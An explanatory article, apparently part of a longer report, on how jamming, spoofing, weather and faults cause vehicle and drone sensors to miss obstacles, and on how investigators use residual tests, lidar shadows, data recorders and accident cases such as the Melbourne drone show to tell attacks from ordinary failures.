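Suppose a radar normally detects a car at 160 metres, and a child's echo is a hundredth as strong as the car's. The radar would detect the child at 51 metres. If the noise floor rises 16-fold, those distances fall to 80 and 25 metres. The car in the earlier examples needs 34 metres to stop from 70 kilometres an hour, so it could still stop in time for the other car but not for the child. A driver might notice nothing wrong, because the radar would still detect traffic.

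Spoofing adds false echoes with a plausible distance and speed. A false echo may look like a vehicle, and a strong one can mask a weaker real echo nearby.

Yan, Xu and Liu showed several of these effects on a stationary Tesla Model S at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2016. When they jammed the radar, the object ahead disappeared from the car's display. They also jammed and spoofed the ultrasonic sensors, which could hide a real obstacle or create a false one. In another test, they sent no false signal but wrapped an object in sound-absorbing foam, so the sensors received too little echo, as they might from a child in a thick coat. These results are ten years old and come from one generation of cars, so they don't show how current models would react.

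### Satellite positioning

A camera, lidar or radar measures obstacles relative to the vehicle, so losing GNSS does not by itself stop an obstacle detector from working. Under jamming, the receiver typically reports weaker reception from many satellites at once and then no position. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver continues to report good reception and a position, but the position is wrong.

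A drone whose sensors are jammed or spoofed can fly into obstacles it would otherwise have avoided. In 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a hovering helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take over.

A smaller error can be dangerous too. Suppose a drone uses GNSS to hold its height at 30 metres, and a false signal makes its reported height rise by half a metre a second. The drone descends at the same rate to compensate, and after 20 seconds it is at 20 metres, perhaps level with a power line. Even with its lidar working perfectly, the drone could fly into the line, because the lidar in the earlier example was certain to hit a thin horizontal wire with a beam only within 1.4 metres. A drone that also measures height by air pressure or with a downward-facing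 sensor can check for this error.

A wrong position can also cause a miss directly if the software uses a map to place its mask and discards lidar points outside it. If the car's estimated position is 2 metres too far to the left, the mask is also 2 metres out of place, and the software may discard the points from a child standing just inside the real edge of the road. Such an error can come from the lidar as well as from GNSS. In *SLAMSpoof*, interference with the lidar shifted a ground robot's estimated position by several metres.

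### Rain, dirt and neighbouring sensors

Most disturbances on the road are presumably accidental, but many look like attacks in the sensor data. A raindrop or speck of mud near a lidar can return a strong reflection from so close that the software discards it. If the lidar keeps only the strongest return, it loses the object behind the drop or speck, just as in the removal experiments. A patch of mud can block a range of directions and leave an empty wedge in the scan. Heavy rain, snow and dust scatter false points through the scene, much like the speckle from jamming, although they also weaken the returns from distant objects.

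Rain and snow had effects like these in the Amazon drone crashes in Oregon and in two of the Tesla crashes described earlier. An investigator with only the drones' altitude readings or the cars' blank pictures might have suspected interference.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use a mirror, rather than a laser, to add a false object to a lidar's data or hide a real one. The lidar measures the length of the reflected path correctly but places the object straight ahead, behind the mirror. A shop window or a polished lorry could do the same by accident. The paper also points out that a lidar detection with no match in the camera picture is weak evidence of spoofing, because darkness or an obstruction often causes this.

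Neighbouring sensors also interfere with one another. Two lidars that scan the same area can pick up each other's pulses. Radars on nearby cars can raise each other's noise floor or produce brief false echoes. Ultrasonic sensors can pick up pulses from the car in the next parking space, or noise from a lorry's air brakes. The palm-sized drone described earlier had the same trouble with its own propellers.

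Ordinary surroundings can also affect GNSS in ways that resemble jamming or spoofing. A tunnel or bridge blocks satellite signals, with much the same effect as jamming, and tall buildings reflect them, which can shift the reported position by many metres. A delivery robot beside a glass tower may therefore report a plausible but wrong position when nobody has spoofed it.

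## How to tell a missed detection from interference

A car's planner receives a report that the road is clear both when an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data and when the detector overlooks one. A moving vehicle has a fraction of a second to detect the problem, and slowing down is usually the right response to either. The cause matters afterwards, because retraining a detector does not stop a jammer. An investigator has months to find the cause but can use only the data that the vehicle saved.

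### Checks while the vehicle is moving

The simplest checks measure the quality of a signal, not its content. A program can count the laser pulses that return from each direction, the camera pixels stuck at full brightness and the satellites the GNSS receiver picks up. It can also monitor the radar's noise floor. An ordinary mistake by the detector changes none of these measurements. Jamming usually changes at least one, but so do mud, fog and tunnels, and a careful spoofer may change none. These checks can therefore show that something has disturbed a sensor, but they can seldom show what caused the disturbance.

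A more sensitive check compares a sensor's reading with the value that other information predicts. The difference between the two is the *residual*. Because every sensor is slightly inaccurate, some difference is normal, and the test allows for it:

test value = residual² ÷ (variance of the sensor's error + variance of the prediction's error)

The variance is the square of the typical error. If nothing is wrong and the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the test value exceeds 6.63 in 1 percent of checks, so a designer might set the limit there.

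In the earlier example, the drone tries to hold its height at 30 metres, but a false GNSS signal makes it sink by half a metre a second while its GNSS height stays at 30. An air-pressure sensor measures the true height. Suppose the typical error is 1.2 metres for GNSS and 0.9 metres for air pressure. The variances are then 1.44 and 0.81, which add up to 2.25.

| Time | GNSS height | Pressure height | Residual | Test value | Result |
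|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 29 m | 1 m | 0.4 | Pass |
| 6 seconds | 30 m | 27 m | 3 m | 4.0 | Pass |
| 8 seconds | 30 m | 26 m | 4 m | 7.1 | Fail |
| 20 seconds | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | 44.4 | Fail |

The alarm comes after about 8 seconds, when the drone is still 6 metres above the power line. But if the drone ran this check ten times a second, it would also raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. A limit of 10.8 would reduce false alarms to one every 100 seconds, but it would delay the real alarm by about 2 seconds.

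The prediction has to come from a source that the interference does not affect. If the program predicted each GNSS height from the previous GNSS height, the residual would stay near zero all the way down.

The same test can catch a lidar that places a car at 25 metres when the camera and radar place it at 20, but it cannot catch an object that every sensor misses. If the camera, lidar and radar all fail to detect a crouching toddler, their outputs all show a clear road, and there is no residual to test. Sensors tend to miss small and low objects together, because a child who covers few pixels also receives few laser pulses and returns a weak radar echo.

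### Finding the sensor that is wrong

When sensors disagree, it may be unclear which one is right. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) added 18 tests to the Apollo driving platform and ran it in a simulator. The tests compare four lists of obstacles, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the fusion step. For each of the six pairs of lists, they check whether the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 metres) and their classes match.

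The test for misses compares only the two counts. If the lidar misses a child but reports a phantom object elsewhere, the counts match and the test passes. The test also covers only the area that both sensors can see, so it can't detect a miss when a toddler is below the lower edge of the camera's picture.

To decide which list is wrong, one version of the program looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results. If only the lidar misses a pedestrian, the other three lists still include the pedestrian, so the smallest explanation is a lidar fault. But if the fusion step follows the lidar and drops the pedestrian too, the lists are split two against two. This version can't tell whether the lidar and fusion lists are missing a real pedestrian or the camera and radar lists contain a false one, because each explanation involves two faults. Other versions break such ties using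 how often each fault occurred in past data.

An earlier paper gives the general limit. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied a result from the 1960s and 1970s about computers that check one another. A system of *n* modules can be sure of identifying up to *t* faulty ones only if

n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least *t* other modules check each module. (There is also a condition on how the checks connect.) Identifying one faulty sensor therefore takes at least three sensors, and identifying two takes five. A robot with one camera and one lidar can notice a disagreement, but cannot settle it by comparison alone. The number of sensors is not enough by itself, either. In the paper's example, five modules stand in a ring and each checks only the next one, which is enough to identify one fault but not two.

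The limit applies to attacks as well as faults. If a camera and a radar both miss a child whom the lidar has detected, the explanation involving the fewest faulty or attacked sensors is that the lidar is wrong. A system that acted on that explanation would ignore the only sensor that was right.

In the 2022 simulations, which included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, some of the programs identified faults more accurately than simpler rules did. They took less than 5 milliseconds per check and, in some scenarios, gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash. Antonante and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse a program can do in future than in its tests. For a system with 16 possible failures and 1,000 test examples, the average number of wrong verdicts will be at most 0.7 higher than in the tests, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is loose, since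 a single wrong verdict can mean a missed pedestrian. With 100,000 examples, it shrinks to 0.07. The formula also assumes that future failures resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can easily break that assumption by trying something new.

### Shadows and vanishing objects

A solid object blocks laser pulses, so it leaves a gap in the lidar points behind it. This *shadow* remains even if the detector overlooks the object. Its length on flat ground is

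shadow length = distance × object height ÷ (sensor height − object height)

With a lidar 1.8 metres up, a 1-metre child 20 metres away casts a shadow 25 metres long.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) describes a program that searches for shadows, the gaps that objects leave in lidar data, in an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the car. The program then traces each shadow back towards the lidar and looks for points from whatever caused it. In 7,480 scenes from KITTI, it matched shadows to 10,259 of 10,426 labelled objects (98.4 percent). The 167 it missed stood near the edge of the area, so their shadows fell outside it. The false-positive rate was 11.9 percent, mostly from road dividers and traffic lights, which are real objects that KITTI does not label.

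The program took 36.5 seconds per scene, which is too slow for a car to use while driving but fast enough for an investigator. Hau and colleagues simulated attacks by deleting the object's label and leaving the lidar data unchanged, which is closer to an ordinary miss than to the removal experiments described earlier. When an attack removes all of an object's points, the program has no points to trace the shadow back to.

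A shadow in the lidar data with a normal cluster of points in front of it suggests that the sensor worked and the detector failed. A gap with no points in front of it suggests interference, a dirty lidar cover or a surface that reflects very little light.

Low objects cast short shadows. A 15-centimetre box at 20 metres casts a shadow 1.8 metres long and about 16 centimetres wide. On a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart, neighbouring rings of points on the road are 1.7 metres apart at that distance, so the shadow is hardly longer than the normal gap between rings. The program also divides the ground into cells 30 centimetres wide, about twice the width of the shadow.

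Checks over time work because objects do not vanish. A child running at 3 metres a second moves only 30 centimetres between two lidar scans a tenth of a second apart. If a tracked child disappears from the data and nothing has come between the child and the car, either the detector has failed or something has disturbed the sensor. Antonante and colleagues included such checks, which shift each obstacle to its expected position and compare it with the next set of detections. The method can't help with a child the system has never detected. It also gives false warnings when low objects fall between lidar beams and drop out of the data.

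### Faults that resemble attacks

Security researchers have long adapted fault detectors to find attacks. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) argues that the same mathematics works for both faults and attacks, but that models of attacks involve more uncertainty. A broken sensor tends to fail in a few familiar ways, such as freezing at one value, whereas an attacker can choose which sensors report false values and what those values are. If an attacker controls one or two of four sensors, a program has to consider ten possible combinations of compromised sensors.

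Detecting a problem is much easier than identifying its cause. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, states that most methods for detecting sensor attacks cannot distinguish an attack from a faulty reading. It discusses one exception, which models *transient faults* (short failures that end by themselves, such as the loss of GPS in a tunnel). This method needs several sensors that measure the same quantity, and it does not cover permanent faults, such as a cut wire, or an attacker who imitates a transient fault.

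The length of a GNSS failure isn't enough to tell a fault from an attack. Suppose a car's software accepts failures of up to two minutes, long enough for most tunnels, and reports anything longer as an attack. It would report a broken antenna cable as an attack. It would also mistake 110 seconds of jamming for a tunnel, although a car at 80 kilometres an hour travels 2.4 kilometres in that time.

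In *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), an older method falsely indicated an attack when the only problem was a faulty actuator (a part that moves the machine, such as a motor). The paper's own method uses separate residuals (differences between measured and expected behavior) for faults and attacks. In one test, it distinguished a hidden attack from an actuator fault that began 5 seconds later and sensor faults that began 5 seconds after that. This separation depends on the system meeting a mathematical condition. Otherwise, an attacker can cancel the attack's effect on the residual.

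### What to do after an accident

An investigator first needs to save the raw sensor data, because vehicles soon overwrite it. One camera that takes ten full-colour pictures a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produces about 224 gigabytes an hour before compression, and the Uber test car had eleven cameras. The investigator also needs the exact software version, its settings and the sensors' calibration, as well as photographs of the sensor covers taken before anyone wipes them, since a smear of mud may explain the failure.

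The next steps are to look for the object in the raw data and to run the same software on that data again. The two results narrow down the cause:

| Raw data | Rerun | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Object clearly recorded | Misses it again | The detector or a filter failed |
| Object clearly recorded | Finds it | The computer was overloaded, lost data or started from a different state |
| Object faint or absent, rest of the scene normal | Misses it again | The object was hidden, out of view or returned too little signal |
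| Object faint or absent, scene abnormal | Misses it again | Weather, dirt, a hardware fault, a nearby device or an attack |

In the first case, the investigator can save the output of every step to find where the object disappeared. If the child's lidar points are present before ground removal and absent after it, the ground filter caused the miss. A recurring miss can still have a deliberate cause, because a painted pattern would fool the detector again in the rerun. The investigator can check by editing the pattern out of the picture and running the detector again.

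Abnormal raw data can come from an attack, but dirt, rain and hardware faults are more common causes. Dirt on the sensor keeps blocking the same part of the view wherever the vehicle goes, while a roadside device affects the sensor only near one place. Rain should appear in weather records and in the data of other vehicles nearby. A hardware fault may recur on a test bench.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has published several drone cases in which the data might have suggested an attack. At a light show in Durham in March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 climbed to 196 metres and left its permitted area. Its position and height estimates were wrong, as they would be if its satellite signal had been spoofed. According to AAIB (2025), the cause was vibration, possibly from a worn motor. Only one drone climbed out of formation, which also points to a fault in that drone,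 because a false satellite signal would probably have affected its neighbours too.

Twelve days earlier, a drone in Wales fell after receiving a series of erroneous control inputs. It was on its first flight with a new transponder, a radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's position, and AAIB considers it likely that the transponder contributed to the interference. AAIB (2026) reports that in December 2025, a test drone on Salisbury Plain strayed outside its permitted area because of a fault in its navigation module. In a 2019 case, a drone took off from a road bridge over a railway, drifted away from its pilot and crashed. The flight alone could not establish the cause, but a later compass check at the site did. The operator found errors of up to 140 degrees above the high-voltage cables, according to AAIB.

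### How much a warning sign is worth

Attacks are presumably so rare that even a good warning sign is usually a false one. Suppose that interference causes 1 miss in 1,000, and that a certain sign, such as an empty wedge in the lidar data, appears in 90 percent of those misses and in 2 percent of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 misses:

| Misses | From interference | Ordinary | Chance of interference |
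|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| With the first sign | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| With a second, independent sign as well | 81 | 40 | 67% |

The first sign makes interference about 43 times as likely, but 96 percent of the misses that show it are ordinary. If a second sign has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it raises the chance of interference to 67 percent.

Real signs are seldom independent, because one harmless cause can produce several. Mud on a lidar leaves an empty wedge in its scan and also makes its readings differ from the camera's. If half of the ordinary misses with the first sign also show the second, 999 ordinary misses remain in the last row instead of 40, and the chance of interference is only 8 percent. An investigator therefore learns more from a separate source, such as a security camera or another vehicle's receiver, than from a second alarm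 on the same sensor.

How often interference causes misses in a given place matters as much as the signs do. Where jammers cause 1 miss in 20, a single sign would raise the chance of interference to 70 percent. These figures are invented, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of the real rate.

### A drone show in Melbourne

On July 14, 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water. In *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, examined and rejected three kinds of interference as explanations. The drones had no obstacle sensors, so this was not a missed detection, but the investigators faced the same problem of telling an attack from an ordinary failure.

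The first possibility was radio interference with satellite positioning. The operator had set up a device to monitor the radio spectrum, and the pilot reported nothing unusual before the show. Eight minutes before launch, every drone was receiving signals from at least 23 satellites and had a precise position. The second possibility was spoofing. The positions on the control computer matched those in security camera footage, and they would not have matched if the drones had been receiving false positions. The third possibility was a hostile takeover. The computer showed no commands or changes of flight mode except those from the pilot or the drones' own safety logic. Hundreds of drones also reported that they were out of position, which they probably would not have done if an intruder had sent them elsewhere.

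The ATSB concluded that the cause was wind. The drones' wind limit was 8 metres a second, but the control computer showed 18.5 as they moved over the harbour. Neither pilot knew that the screen displayed the wind speed. According to the flight logs, the drones could not hold their positions even with their motors at full power and tilted by up to 53 degrees.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. The spectrum check took place before the flight. The comparison with the cameras covers the launch but not the crashes, because a status window hid the map once the drones began to move towards the harbour, and the operator's screen recording did not include the underlying data. The wind reading was not fully independent of GNSS, because the software calculated it partly from the drones' positions.

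Sources other than the drones also showed strong wind. Thirty-six minutes before launch, a handheld gauge had registered a gust of 15 metres a second. An airport about 11 kilometres away recorded gusts of 13 to 15 metres a second, and flags near the harbour stood straight out. The ATSB's conclusion is convincing because the wind explains the whole sequence and several separate sources confirm that it was strong.

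Investigators have also confirmed interference. At a show with 70 drones in Dortmund, Germany, on September 21, 2024, "GPS jamming/spoofing" disrupted the drones' navigation shortly after take-off, and the control system shut off their motors. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Drotek Io Star, Saturday 21 September 2024* (2025) cites a file from the German accident investigators but gives no evidence for the finding. It also does not specify whether the signal was jammed or spoofed, although the two normally leave different traces in a receiver's log.

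In a third case, some drones in a 2024 show at Angle Lake, near Seattle, suddenly lost GPS and came down in the water. DroneLife (2024) discussed illegal jammers as a possible danger, but the federal investigation was still under way. Loss of signal alone doesn't prove jamming, since a faulty receiver can also lose the signal.

### What vehicles must record

If a vehicle saves only its list of detected objects, investigators cannot tell from that list why a child is missing. The detector may have overlooked the child, a filter may have deleted the child's lidar points, an attack may have removed them, or a van may have hidden the child. Investigators also can't rerun the software, because its input wasn't saved. Even a saved lidar point cloud is partly processed, because the lidar has already discarded most of the raw signal.

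New rules will help somewhat. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require every such vehicle to have a data storage system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, says the system must record events such as switching automated driving on or off. Around a trigger such as a collision, it must also record the vehicle's motion and "sensor information" over time.

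An April 2026 correction to the draft made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 97 metres in 7 seconds, so the images should cover most of the approach to a pedestrian. If they showed a child in plain view who was missing from the list of detected objects, an investigator would know that the system had failed to report the child.

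The images would not show whether the lidar had also recorded the child, which investigators would need to know to tell a detector's mistake from an attack on the lidar. "Sensor information" could mean anything from a fault code to the full data, and the UN working group's definitions for recording "detected objects", listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), concern processed results. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from the British transport research company TRL, explains that the recordings help to establish what happened and how the system responded. Finding out why the system missed something may require raw data that the manufacturer chose to keep.

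The new UN Regulation No. 185 applies to road vehicles such as cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so it leaves out drones and pavement robots. It also does not bind the US, which supported the rules but does not apply UN Regulations directly. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* reports that China has its own mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, in effect since January 1, 2026.

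A miss that causes no collision may leave no detailed record. In March 2026 the UN working group was still discussing whether a second phase of the rules should cover near misses, and members wanted a clearer definition of the term first, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A car can't use a missed detection to trigger a recording, because its software doesn't register the miss. It could save its raw data whenever it brakes hard or its sensors give conflicting readings, but neither happens when it drives past an undetected toddler on the pavement.
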